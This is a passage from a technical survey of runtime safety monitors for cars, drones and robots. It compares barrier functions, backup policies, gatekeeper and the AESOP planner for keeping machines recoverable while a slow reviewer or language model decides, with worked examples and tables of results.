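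Malik restricts the certificate to states within the speed limit and relies on the controller to keep the car there. No controller can do this from every permitted state with 6 m/s² of braking. The reported runs did not expose this error, so the rate bound needs its own proof, not just successful simulations.

### How much road a review needs

A cruder rate gives a sound bound. Cap the car's speed at 20 m/s, let the obstacle be stationary, and subtract the stopping distance at top speed from the gap:

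h = d − 20²/(2·6) = d − 33.3 m

This margin falls at the speed of the car, which is never more than 20 m/s. So α = 20 and Φ = h/20. With samples every 0.05 s, the two sampling periods add 0.1 s, and the request has to begin at the latest when the obstacle is at the distance

d = 33.3 + 20(L + 0.1)

| Review latency | Road covered while waiting | Road for stopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 42 m | 33 m | 75 m |
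| 10 s | 202 m | 33 m | 235 m |
| 18.88 s | 380 m | 33 m | 413 m |

The car must therefore detect the obstacle from 235 m away to use a ten-second review without slowing down. Doubling the braking to 12 m/s² would reduce the required distance by less than 17 m, whatever the latency. Halving the speed would reduce the distance for a ten-second review to 109 m. The bound does not cover an oncoming vehicle, because the gap would then close faster than 20 m/s.

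### Bounds for one sampling period

Most other methods predict the path only as far as the next sample or two. They work well for deciding when to switch, but their predictions usually become too cautious when extended to the length of a review.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, predict the barrier function h itself. Given the command that the nominal controller proposes, their monitor estimates h one control period η later with a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the current value of h and its derivatives. It then subtracts the largest possible error of the estimate. If the result is zero or less, the fallback controller takes over. The fallback controller also takes over if the state could leave its operating limits within that period, because the error bound applies only inside those limits.

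For the car with h = d − v²/2b and a constant acceleration u, the expansion stops after two terms and is exact:

h(η) = h − (1 + u/b)(vη + uη²/2)

At 15 m/s, with an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a period of 0.1 s, the car loses 2.01 m of margin. The monitor must therefore switch if h is 2.01 m or less.

With n terms, the error bound grows with the power n + 1 of the period. Lengthening the period from 0.1 s to a 10 s review multiplies the error bound of a two-term expansion by a million if everything else stays the same. The published proof also has a small gap, because it treats the value predicted for the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period. This is correct if h falls steadily, as it does for the car, but h could also dip below zero and recover before the period ends. A careful implementation would use the lowest value predicted over the period.

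Under the simpler rule for returning control, the nominal controller may resume if h would stay above zero for at least m more periods at its current rate of change and the state is far enough from its operating limits. Damare and colleagues call this rule a heuristic, but a wrong guess does no harm because the system would switch back in time at the next check. They applied the design to voltage control in a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, with a neural network as the nominal controller. They report that the system stayed safe even when an attacker interfered with the neural network.

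Self-triggered control calculates in advance how long it can hold a command. Yang, Belta and Tron (2019), in *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, solve the quadratic program of a safety filter once, hold the resulting command, and calculate a "safe period" during which the barrier condition will certainly remain true. They do not simulate the path. They use a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how strongly the system's rate of change can vary from one state to another. If the state is initially changing at the rate r, then after t seconds it has moved by at most

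(r/K)(e^(Kt) − 1)

The bound needs very little information about the system, but it grows exponentially. *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions* (2020) describes a related controller that updates its commands when a condition is met. It guarantees a minimum time between updates in exchange for an arbitrarily small enlargement of the safe set. *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (2020) calculates the longest time before the next update for a system whose equations are learned from data, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

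*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, makes no assumption about what the nominal controller will do. Every Δ seconds, the monitor checks whether any sequence of possible commands could take the system out of the region φ_safe within 2Δ. If so, it switches to the fallback controller. Checking two periods ahead ensures that the fallback controller runs at least once before the system can leave the region. In the drone example, Δ is 150 ms, so the monitor checks 0.3 s ahead.

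This time-to-failure test resembles the look-ahead rule that Miller and colleagues refute, but SOTER makes the test sound by also requiring the fallback controller to keep the system inside φ_safe from every state in φ_safe. For the car, φ_safe could therefore be the states with h ≥ 0, but not all states with a positive gap. Desai and colleagues also prove that it is safe to return control to the nominal controller, which may resume only in a smaller region from which no command can take the system out of φ_safe within 2Δ. The time-to-failure test gives only a yes or no for one fixed horizon, so a monitor that needs a number of seconds would have to repeat it for several horizons.

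The next table compares these predictions for a car that actually holds its speed at 15 m/s. The third column allows any acceleration up to 2 m/s², as SOTER does. The last column uses the exponential bound with K = 1 per second, the value for a simple car whose control input is acceleration.

| Time ahead | Distance covered | Farthest under any command | Exponential bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 1.51 m | 1.58 m |
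| 2 s | 30 m | 34 m | 96 m |
| 10 s | 150 m | 250 m | 330,000 m |

The three bounds barely differ over a tenth of a second. Over ten seconds, the exponential bound is useless, and allowing for any command means starting the wait 352 m from the obstacle, because the car could by then be moving at 35 m/s and need another 102 m to stop. If the monitor can rely on the car to hold its speed, 169 m is enough. A speed limit that the nominal controller cannot override is therefore very useful to a system that has to wait.

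### Computing everything the system can reach

Reachability analysis replaces these simple bounds with a calculation of all the states that the system could reach. It can handle complicated machines with several modes of operation, but Yang and colleagues explain that it becomes harder over long periods. The calculated set must be slightly too large to be safe, and the excess tends to grow as the calculation extends further ahead. If the horizon is unlimited, the calculation may never converge. They therefore use a barrier function to find the recoverable states and use reachability only for the short step to the next sample. If even this step takes too long to calculate on board, an engineer can divide the states and commands into regions in advance and store what the system can reach from each. The stored results are quick to look up but more conservative.

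Small processors can do some of this work during operation. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combines calculations made in advance with new ones for the current state. On an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep balanced, this more than doubled the region that could be verified as safe. The software ran on ARM processors and Atmel microcontrollers.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can calculate the horizon for every state at once by working backwards in time from the unsafe states. For a known controller, a solver finds the states that lead to failure within one short step, then within two, and so on. The step at which a state first appears gives its time to unsafe. If the solver instead assumes the best command at every step, the states that never appear make up the largest set in which the system can remain safe. The time until the system leaves that set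 under the nominal controller is the latest deadline possible with any fallback controller.

The results are as exact as the model and grid allow, but the grid for the simplified fighter jet would need 40 petabytes at four bytes per point. Malik considers such functions too computationally demanding to evaluate during operation and proposes converting them in advance into a time bound. Researchers also train neural networks to approximate them, which saves memory, but the network's accuracy must still be proved. A monitor that cannot use either method can still simulate the fallback controller from successive points on the predicted path and search for the last point from which the controller succeeds.

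## Backup policies and the last safe moment to switch

A monitor needs a simulator and a backup policy to find the last point on the nominal path from which a switch still works. A backup policy is a fallback controller that brings the system into an invariant set and keeps it there. For a car, the policy is to brake fully and then stand still. A program can test whether any state is recoverable by simulating the backup policy from it, so there is no need to derive a formula for the recoverable set or compute it on a grid.

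### From a small invariant set to a large recoverable one

Most machines have a small invariant set I that is easy to find. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives the examples of a walking robot standing upright, a quadcopter hovering and a swimming robot treading water. A robot confined to such a set could not travel, so the designer uses the backup policy to enlarge it. For a chosen horizon of T seconds, the recoverable set R contains the states from which the simulated backup path stays in the safe set S and ends in I.

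With T = 0, R is just I. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, prove that a longer horizon never makes R smaller. For a car that brakes at 6 m/s², the horizon limits the speeds that R can include:

| Horizon | Highest speed in R | Room needed at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6 m/s | 3 m |
| 2.5 s | 15 m/s | 18.75 m |
| 5 s | 30 m/s | 75 m |

The backup policy also keeps the system inside R forever, although the simulation covers only T seconds. To see why, suppose the system starts at a state x in R and follows the backup policy for s seconds, where s is less than T, reaching a new state y.

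1. The path from y is the remainder of the path from x. It therefore stays in S for the next T − s seconds and is then in I.
2. The backup policy never leaves I, so the path stays in I for the s seconds after that. Since I lies inside S, the path is still safe.
3. The path from y thus stays in S for T seconds and ends in I, which means that y is also in R.

If s is T or more, the system is already in I, which is part of R. In either case, the system has not left R.

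Testing one state takes far less computation than finding the whole set. According to Chen and colleagues, Hamilton–Jacobi methods can handle at most four or five state variables, and searches for polynomial barrier functions about eight to ten. Their own method ran on a quadrotor model with 16 state variables in about 33 ms per update. Bastani adds that simulation works better in new surroundings. A proof made before deployment has to cover every arrangement of obstacles the robot might meet, whereas a simulation only has to cover the obstacles the robot has just detected.

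An unstable resting state, such as a pole balanced upright on a cart, needs a larger invariant region around it. Bastani adds a feedback controller to steady the pole, and computes a region around the upright position from which the controller provably succeeds. The computation requires polynomial equations of motion. For machines with other equations, Bastani uses polynomial approximations, which are very accurate in practice, but the proof then no longer strictly applies.

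### Constraining every command

The simulated backup path also yields a barrier function. Let φ be the safety margin, which is non-negative exactly on S, and let φ_I be a function that is non-negative exactly on I. Then define

h(x) = min { lowest φ on the backup path from x, φ_I at the end of the path }

This h is non-negative exactly on R. For the car, it is the familiar d − v²/2b.

A backup control barrier function is an h of this kind, and Chen and colleagues use it in a safety filter. At each update the filter simulates the backup path and calculates how a small change in the present state would shift every point on it. From this it obtains the effect of the present command on the margin several seconds ahead. A minimum over many points can have corners where it has no derivative, so the filter applies the barrier condition to each point on the path:

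rate of change of φ at the point ≥ −α(φ at the point)

A similar condition applies to φ_I at the end. Together these conditions are somewhat stricter than the condition on h, and they imply it.

Inside R, some available command always satisfies these conditions. If the system applies the backup command, it moves along the path the filter has just simulated. The rate of change of the predicted margin at each later moment is then zero, so the condition holds. At the end of the path, the condition holds if the designer has chosen α to suit the backup policy inside I.

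The method also lets the designer use distance alone as the margin, because braking immediately changes how far from the obstacle the car would stop.

The filter uses the backup policy only to construct the constraints and doesn't need to hand control to it. As with other barrier filters, the system can wait indefinitely for a reviewer if the model is right. However, this method takes more computing time. For a car model with three state variables, the simulation took 1.4 ms and the quadratic program 3.6 ms, compared with about 0.5 ms for a filter that had its barrier function ready in advance.

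### Checking one step at a time

Model predictive shielding, which Bastani developed for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, switches between two controllers instead of adjusting commands. At each update, the monitor simulates one step of the nominal controller followed by the backup policy. If the backup policy reaches I within a fixed number of steps without leaving S in the simulation, the nominal controller acts; otherwise, the backup policy does.

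This is Yang and colleagues' rule, except that it uses a simulation instead of sets computed in advance and considers only the nominal controller's actual command instead of every possible one. The same induction proves it safe if the system starts in I.

The guarantee holds even if the computer is slow. If the simulation runs out of time, the monitor can treat the next state as unrecoverable, which at worst causes an unnecessary switch. The nominal controller regains control as soon as a check succeeds, so a running robot that has begun to slow down under the backup policy can speed up again without first stopping.

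Each check covers only one step, which is a drawback for a system that is waiting for a reviewer. If the reviewer needs five seconds and the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the nominal controller has to pass about fifty checks in a row, and the first result doesn't indicate whether it will pass the rest.

### Searching for the longest certified time

Gatekeeper uses the same simulation but varies the moment of the switch. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define the switching time, here written W, as follows:

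W(x) = the longest time t, up to a search horizon H, such that t seconds under the nominal controller followed by T seconds under the backup policy stay in S and end in I

The original program tests the longest time first, then progressively shorter times on a grid until a simulation succeeds. Between searches it counts W down. For the car at 15 m/s with 50 m to go, a grid of 0.1 s gives W = 2.0 s, which is the switching deadline of 2.08 s rounded down.

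W is the certified length of time that the nominal controller may keep running while a reviewer decides. If the review latency L is at most W, the system can continue its task and still switch safely to the backup if no answer comes. W serves the same purpose as Malik's time budget, but the designer does not have to prove how fast a margin can shrink.

In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) describe a monitor that always stores a committed trajectory, made up of a nominal stretch followed by a backup manoeuvre. A new trajectory replaces the stored one only if it passes the check. If the search finds none that passes, the system keeps following the stored trajectory and switches to the backup at the scheduled time. A late reviewer therefore cannot prevent the switch, and the system stays safe indefinitely provided that it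 had a valid trajectory at the start.

The certificate is valid only if the nominal controller behaves as it did in the simulation. This is hard to ensure with a neural network that reacts to camera images, because the monitor would have to predict the images as well. Agrawal and Panagou avoid much of the problem by checking a fixed trajectory from a planner, which a simpler controller then follows. A system that has to wait for a reviewer could likewise freeze its current plan until the verdict arrives. The network could then not change the plan during the review, but the system would still have to follow it accurately.

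Agrawal and Panagou's version of gatekeeper chooses the switching time with the lowest cost, which is not necessarily the latest. The cost measures deviation from the nominal plan, so it is zero until the switch, and a perfect planner could reduce the total by at most the cost that comes after. Suppose the cost counts the seconds spent off the nominal plan within a 10 s horizon. If the switch comes after 6 s, no other safe plan could reduce the cost by more than 4 s. For aircraft flying in formation around danger zones, they report finding nearly optimal plans in 1% of the time that IPOPT, a general optimisation program, needed.

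There is less evidence from real machines. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) describes flights by a team of small Crazyflie quadcopters that had to break and re-form their formation. Frequent replanning and information sharing on board were too difficult, so the researchers computed the trajectories beforehand and used a motion-capture system to help the quadcopters follow them. This test can show that real quadcopters can fly the certified paths, but not that they can certify new ones in flight.

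### How the three methods compare

Kim and colleagues compare the methods by the states in which each one leaves the nominal command unchanged. A larger set means fewer interventions. They prove two relations:

- Gatekeeper accepts the nominal command in every state in which model predictive shielding does. One step is among the switching times that gatekeeper tries, so shielding is a special case of it.
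- Gatekeeper also accepts it in every state around which the backup barrier filter is inactive, meaning that the filter leaves the command unchanged in that state and in all nearby states of R. The nominal controller can then run for at least a short time without leaving R, and a switch at the end of that time works.

The second result assumes that gatekeeper can try arbitrarily short switching times. If it tries times on a grid instead, the only valid time might be shorter than one step, and gatekeeper would miss it.

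The review attributes the extra interventions to what it calls "safety evaluation on backup". The barrier filter and shielding accept the nominal controller only if an immediate or almost immediate backup manoeuvre would succeed, even if the nominal path is safe. In the simplest simulation, a point with limited acceleration moves past a circular obstacle. The nominal controller steers it to a line on one side of the obstacle, and the backup policy steers it to a line on the other. Switching before the point has passed the obstacle may cause a collision, but switching afterwards is safe. Gatekeeper finds the later switch, while the other methods reject many of the earlier states.

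In a second simulation, a robot must travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at 3 m/s. The robot can move at only 1.5 m/s, but it can hide in a pocket at the side. The backup policy drives the robot to the pocket or, if it has already reached the goal, keeps it there. A third simulation uses a car model with eight state variables on a five-lane highway. The car's own lane is clear, but its backup policy is to change to a lane on the far side of another vehicle.

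| | Backup barrier filter | Model predictive shielding | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: nominal controller in use | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: robot reached the goal | no | no | yes |
| Hallway: average certified time | – | 0.06 s | 6.00 s |
| Hallway: computing time per update | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms |
| Highway: nominal controller in use | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |

With the first two methods, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it hid there once, let the obstacle pass and then continued. Simulating all the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time to 1.3 ms without changing its behaviour. On the highway, the vehicle changed lanes for no reason with the first two methods but drove straight on with gatekeeper.

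The figures are averages over only five trials per scenario, and Panagou, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop gatekeeper. The highway scenario also uses an awkward backup policy. Braking in the car's own clear lane would probably have passed the check almost everywhere, so part of gatekeeper's advantage there comes from the choice of policy. The proofs are stronger evidence than the percentages, but they don't show how large the advantage is in practice.

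Gatekeeper's additional freedom has a drawback during a review. In the states where gatekeeper accepts the nominal command and shielding does not, a switch after the next step fails the check, so the system must continue until a later switch becomes possible. The robot in the hallway might be too far from the pocket to get back before the obstacle arrives, yet close enough to the goal to reach it safely. If the reviewer decides to abort at that moment, obeying immediately could cause the collision.

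W can therefore be longer than the switching deadline D, which requires the system to remain recoverable the whole time. This happens in Miller and colleagues' second example, where the nominal controller passes through an unrecoverable state and returns by itself. Gatekeeper would let that controller run if its search extends two steps ahead. A monitor should use W only if the reviewer can do nothing except approve the rest of the plan or let the scheduled switch happen. If the reviewer must be able to stop the system at any time, every switching time up to the latency L has to pass the check. The parallel version of gatekeeper already simulates all of these times, so it could report both W and D with almost no extra computation. Alternatively, the monitor could delay acting on a verdict to stop until the next safe moment to switch.

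### Replacing the fixed manoeuvre with a plan

Gatekeeper chooses when to start a fixed backup manoeuvre. Safari and Hoagg (2026), in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, point out that the same controller then has to drive the system into the invariant set and hold it there, which often makes the recoverable set much smaller than it could be. They instead use an adjustable plan to reach the invariant set and the backup controller only to hold the system there.

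A predicted-flow barrier function depends on both the present state and the whole path that the system would follow under its current plan. In one example, a wheeled robot stores a four-second plan as 160 numbers, 80 for acceleration and 80 for turning. Every 5 ms, a quadratic program computes the present command and revises the plan to bring the robot closer to its goal. The predicted path must stay safe and end in a backup set, which here contains the states where the robot has enough room to brake (1 m at its top speed of 2 m/s).

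The program always has a solution because it can keep following the existing plan unchanged. If it does so until the plan runs out, the robot will be in the backup set and the backup controller will take over. At any moment, then, the robot has up to four seconds of certified motion left, followed by a safe way to wait.

Safari and Hoagg simulated 100 trips among 46 circular obstacles, with 20 s for each trip:

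| Method | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted-flow barrier functions | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Model predictive control | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Planner with backup barrier filter | 44 | 55 | 0 |
| Planner with ordinary barrier filter | 37 | 55 | 8 |

The paper does not account for one trip with the backup barrier filter. The ordinary filter violated safety when its quadratic program had no solution, the failure that a backup policy prevents. Model predictive control solves a full planning problem at every step and also requires each plan to end in the backup set. It did almost as well as the new method, so most of the new method's improvement over the backup filter probably comes from planning a whole path to a safe end. The new method's main advantage over model predictive control was shorter computing time.

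However, the method replaces the nominal controller instead of supervising it, and it needs a cost function that describes the task. A designer who wants a neural network to stay in control until the reviewer answers would still need a method such as gatekeeper. The experiment also did not include gatekeeper, so it does not show how much an adjustable plan gains over a well-timed switch.

### What limits the certified time

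The choice of backup policy affects the switching deadline. If the car's policy brakes at only 3 m/s², the car needs 37.5 m to stop from 15 m/s. With 50 m to go, the deadline falls from 2.08 s to 0.83 s, even though the brakes are unchanged. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in a lane-keeping problem. Their first backup policy gave a recoverable set clearly smaller than the largest possible one, while a more forceful policy that also brought the car to a stop gave a set almost identical to the largest. However, Kim and colleagues warn that an overly aggressive policy can also shrink the set.

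A computer can check the simulated path only at a finite number of points. At 15 m/s and 0.1 s between points, the car moves 1.5 m from one point to the next, so a model that treats the car as a point could pass through an object 1 m wide without the check detecting it. The monitor can prevent this by requiring extra clearance at every point. The car is never more than 0.05 s, or 0.75 m, from a checked point, so 0.75 m of extra clearance is enough for a fixed object. Chen and colleagues describe a general bound of this kind, which depends on how quickly the path can change. More closely spaced points need less extra clearance but take longer to check.

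Gatekeeper's search has similar limits. It can never certify safety for longer than its horizon H, so a 6 s search cannot cover a 10 s review. In the highway simulation, H was 6 s and the average certified time was also 6.00 s, which suggests that the car could have continued safely for longer. If H is very short or the grid is very coarse, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

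A longer horizon also requires a more accurate model. Without feedback, a constant error of 0.2 m/s² in the predicted acceleration shifts the car's predicted position by 0.6 m after 2.5 s and by 10 m after 10 s. Feedback can keep the car close to its planned path, but not if the plan requires more braking than the car can deliver. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of the simulated 6, a car that switches at the last certified moment hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) accounts for random disturbances by checking a tube of possible paths, which guarantees safety with high probability if the distribution of the disturbances is known.

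## Keeping several recoveries open while a slow model decides

Gatekeeper prepares a single backup manoeuvre, so a reviewer can only approve the current plan or let the backup run. Often the reviewer should choose between several recoveries. A delivery drone whose landing pad is on fire could land in a field or a parking lot, or hover nearby, and the best choice depends on what is at each place. A language model might choose well, but the drone keeps flying while the model writes its answer, and by then the field may be out of reach.

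*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a design that combines a fast detector, a slow language model and a planner that keeps several recoveries available until the model answers.

### From alarm to answer

The anomaly detector uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Before deployment, engineers store the embeddings of scenes from ordinary flights. In flight, an object detector describes each camera image in words, and a small language model computes the embedding of the description. The less this embedding resembles the closest stored ones, the higher the anomaly score. The whole check takes 0.053 s on the drone's onboard computer.

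In most of the experiments, the detector raises an alarm if the score is above the 95th percentile for ordinary scenes. About one ordinary scene in twenty therefore causes an alarm, and the slow model has to sort the harmless alarms from the dangerous ones. It reads the description and a list of the available recoveries, then either lets the drone continue or chooses a recovery.

### Plans that share their first K steps

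Each recovery ends in its own invariant set, for example the states in which the drone has landed in the field. Call these sets I₁ to I_d, and let K be the longest time, in planning steps, that the model may take to answer. At every step, the planner selects a group Y of recoveries. It then computes one nominal plan and one recovery plan for each member of Y, all with a horizon of T steps, where T is greater than K. It minimises the cost of the nominal plan, subject to these conditions:

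- Every plan starts from the present state, follows the equations of motion, and stays in the safe set and within the machine's limits.
- Recovery plan i ends in Iᵢ.
- All plans have the same first command.
- All recovery plans have the same commands for the first K steps.

The last condition keeps the choice open because, whichever recovery the model picks within K steps, the drone has so far flown the beginning of that recovery's plan. In normal operation, the shared first command keeps every recovery available, since the drone executes only that command before it plans again and every recovery starts with it.

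The algorithm has three modes:

1. **No alarm.** The planner looks for a group Y for which the problem has a solution, solves it with the full K and T, and executes the first command.
2. **Waiting.** When the alarm sounds, the planner fixes Y and sends the model its question. After k steps of waiting, it solves the problem with K − k shared steps and a horizon of T − k.
3. **Answer.** If the model chooses recovery y, the planner drops the others and steers the drone into I_y. If the model answers that the scene is harmless, the planner returns to normal operation.

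During the wait, the planner still optimises the nominal plan, so the drone continues towards its goal as far as it can without losing a recovery option. It usually slows down. In one simulated flight, the detector raised an alarm about an unidentified flying object after 2.5 s. The planned recoveries had the drone descend and slow down, and 1.3 s later the model chose to land in a grass field.

### What the theorem covers

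Theorem 1 in the paper assumes that the problem has a solution at the start, that the machine moves exactly as the equations predict, and that the model answers within K steps. It then guarantees three things:

- The system always satisfies its state and command constraints.
- At least one recovery is always feasible.
- If the model chooses recovery y, the system is in I_y no later than T + 1 steps after the alarm, and stays there.

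The proof shows that the problem has a solution at every step of the wait. After one step, the previous recovery plans without their first command still satisfy every condition, because the shared stretch and the horizon are also one step shorter.

In normal operation the required shared stretch stays K steps long, so this argument no longer works for several recoveries at once. One step later, plans that agreed for K steps agree for only K − 1, and the planner may not find new ones that agree for K. A single recovery has no other plan to agree with, so it remains feasible. The theorem therefore guarantees only one recovery before an alarm, which means the model may have little to choose from when it is called. The printed proof also includes the claim that all of Y remains feasible after the model clears an alarm. That doesn't follow, for the same reason, but the theorem is still correct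 because it needs only one member of Y.

The theorem does not guarantee that the detector will detect the danger or that the model will choose well. Sinha and colleagues tested the models on written descriptions of anomalies an air taxi might meet. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a recovery in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 82% and 28%. Both models are out of date, but any reviewer with a miss rate above zero will sometimes let the drone continue towards a burning landing pad. The theorem will still hold when this happens, because the constraints it covers concern position and speed, not fire.

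The assumption of exact motion also did not quite hold on a real quadcopter. The planner's model left out the cushion of air that forms under a drone near a surface, and the motion-capture system had a blind spot above one landing box. The drone made a small jump before it landed.

### An alarm with a bounded miss rate

An earlier design by part of the same team does limit how often the alarm fails, though for a narrower problem. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (model predictive control, which AESOP also uses), Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone consider a machine whose vision system may suddenly become unreliable, for example in rain. The planner computes a nominal plan and a fallback plan with the same first command, and allows for disturbances and ordinary errors in vision. The fallback has to end in a region where the machine can stay safe without vision, as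 a drone can once it has landed in a field.

The team calibrates the alarm with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past examples into an error bound without assuming a particular probability distribution. Engineers record runs in which vision fails and note the anomaly score at the first moment of each failure. Suppose they have N such scores and n of them are higher than the current one. Leaving ties aside, the monitor raises an alarm if

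(n + 1)/(N + 1) ≤ 1 − δ

With N = 99 and δ = 0.1, the current score must be higher than at least ten of the recorded ones. The probability that the monitor misses a failure is then at most

δ + 1/(N + 1) + shift

which is 11% plus the last term. The shift term measures how much failures in deployment differ from the recorded ones. It is zero if the environment is the same and engineers collected the data with the same planner and a perfect alarm. Otherwise, nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. A bound of 5% needs at least 19 recorded failures, and a bound of 1% needs 99.

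Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone tested the method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi. They had trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft would otherwise have failed.

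This approach is hard to transfer to AESOP because bounding the rate of missed dangers requires recorded examples of them, and AESOP is meant for scenes that nobody has recorded. Recordings of ordinary scenes can only be used to bound the rate of false alarms. The earlier design also has no reviewer. Once its alarm sounds, the machine carries out the fallback and cannot return to its task.

### A test with punctual answers

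Sinha and colleagues tested AESOP on 500 simulated quadcopter flights, with the earlier planner as a baseline. The drone could move at up to 1.5 m/s in each direction and had four landing sites: two grass fields, a rooftop and a parking lot. A dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment between 1 and 4 s into each flight. The planning horizon was 4 s and the assumed maximum latency was 1.5 s.

| Planner | Reached the site chosen by the model |
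|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the answer | 15% |
| Keeps recoveries available but ignores latency | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The middle planner is an adapted version of Fallback-Safe MPC that continues its task until the answer arrives. In one flight, it had plans to reach the two fields when the alarm sounded. By the time the model chose a field, the drone had flown on and only had plans for the rooftop and the parking lot, so it crash-landed. This planner is designed to always have some recovery within reach, so part of its low score comes from having to use the site the model chose. It might have done much better if it had been allowed to land at another site.

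The simulation was built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so AESOP's 100% result is expected. The test measures how much ignoring latency worsens results, but not whether the model chose the right site or what happens if its answer is late.

### When the answer is late

The assumed 1.5 s came from another project's report on GPT-4. When Sinha and colleagues timed the models with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 took 3.10 s on average and GPT-4 took 18.88 s. GPT-4, the more accurate model, was far too slow for the simulated drone because its average answer took more than four times as long as the planning horizon.

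For flights with a real quadcopter, the team used GPT-3.5, lengthened the horizon to 10 s, kept the drone below 1 m/s and set K to 4.3 s. This K was the 95th percentile of 500 timed queries, so about one in twenty took longer. At that rate, the chance of at least one late answer in 20 alarms would be 64%. No answer was late in the flights, but the team made only a few flights.

After K steps the recovery plans separate, and the drone can follow only one of them. If the slow model has not decided by then, the algorithm has no instruction for what to do next, because the stretch the plans share would need a negative length. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether a program could choose the recovery when time runs out.

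The proof suggests choosing a default recovery in advance and committing to it if no answer has come by step K. The theorem counts this as an answer, so the drone still reaches an invariant set without violating its constraints. But nobody has judged whether the site is suitable, and the drone might land in a parking lot full of people. A better default is a holding state, such as the hovering zone in the quadcopter test, from which the drone can still act on a late answer. The planner must include that state in Y from the start, and the drone's battery limits how long it can stay there.

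Continuing with the last command is much worse. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this on driving models in simulation, holding the last command whenever a new plan was late. One model needed 1.02 s per plan, missed every deadline and never left the start. However, when the researchers froze the camera image for up to 3 s but let the model keep planning with the current speed and position, collisions stayed near their usual rate.

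*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) reports a similar difference for a simulated delivery robot. An idealised reviewer picked the best of several candidate paths, and its answer arrived up to 5 s late. When the robot followed the old path, success fell sharply at delays beyond 2 s and was near zero at 4 s. When a fast local planner combined the late answer with its own scores, success stayed above 80% even at 5 s. AESOP has some of this advantage because its model names a landing site and the planner computes a path there from the drone's current position, but the site may have changed in the meantime.

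Newer systems also try to use an answer before it is complete, which Sinha and colleagues had suggested as future work. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) describes a navigation system in which a slow model passes its unfinished reasoning to a fast planner one word fragment at a time. In *SafeInferCom* (2026), a separate program checks the plans a model drafts while reasoning and stops the model as soon as one is valid. This can shorten a typical wait, but K has to cover the slowest case, in which no early draft passes.

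### More options, less speed

A designer could avoid late answers by choosing a very large K, but the drone would pay for this in speed and in options. Suppose a car wants to keep open the possibility of stopping in a lay-by 50 m ahead, and it can brake at 6 m/s². If it holds its speed v during the wait, it needs

vK + v²/12 ≤ 50

where K is now in seconds. With a wait of 1.5 s the car can drive at 17 m/s, with 3.1 s at 12 m/s, and with 18.88 s at only 2.6 m/s.

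Keeping several options open is harder than keeping one open. In AESOP's simulation, the drone had 4 s to reach a site, including the wait. After a 1.5 s wait, it has 2.5 s left and can fly at most 3.75 m in either direction along one axis, so two sites can both remain reachable only if they are no more than 7.5 m apart. After a 3.1 s wait, the limit falls to 2.7 m. The fields were about 5 m from the rooftop and the parking lot, so by then the planner could not have kept both a field and one of the other sites available unless the sites were wide.

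A longer horizon T relaxes these limits but requires more computing and a model that stays accurate for longer. Adding sites also increases computing time. The simulated planner solved a separate problem for each combination of two or more sites it considered. Four sites allow 11 such combinations, and ten allow 1,013.

The same trade-off arises in contingency planning for self-driving cars, where a car prepares for several things that other drivers might do. *CoPlanner* (2025) combines one short-term path with several long-term continuations. The branching time, when the continuations separate, corresponds to K. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), branching early is dangerous if the car still doesn't know what the other drivers will do, and branching late makes it overcautious. If the branching time lies beyond the horizon, one series of commands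 has to suit every possibility.

Some newer planners choose when to branch by weighing the value of further information against the drawbacks of delay. A planner waiting for a reviewer has less choice, because it can't make the answer arrive sooner. It could still benefit from the method in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026), which allows several branching times. If a reviewer ruled out the rooftop after two seconds, the planner could drop that option immediately and keep only the others open until the final answer.

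### Reasoning before the alarm

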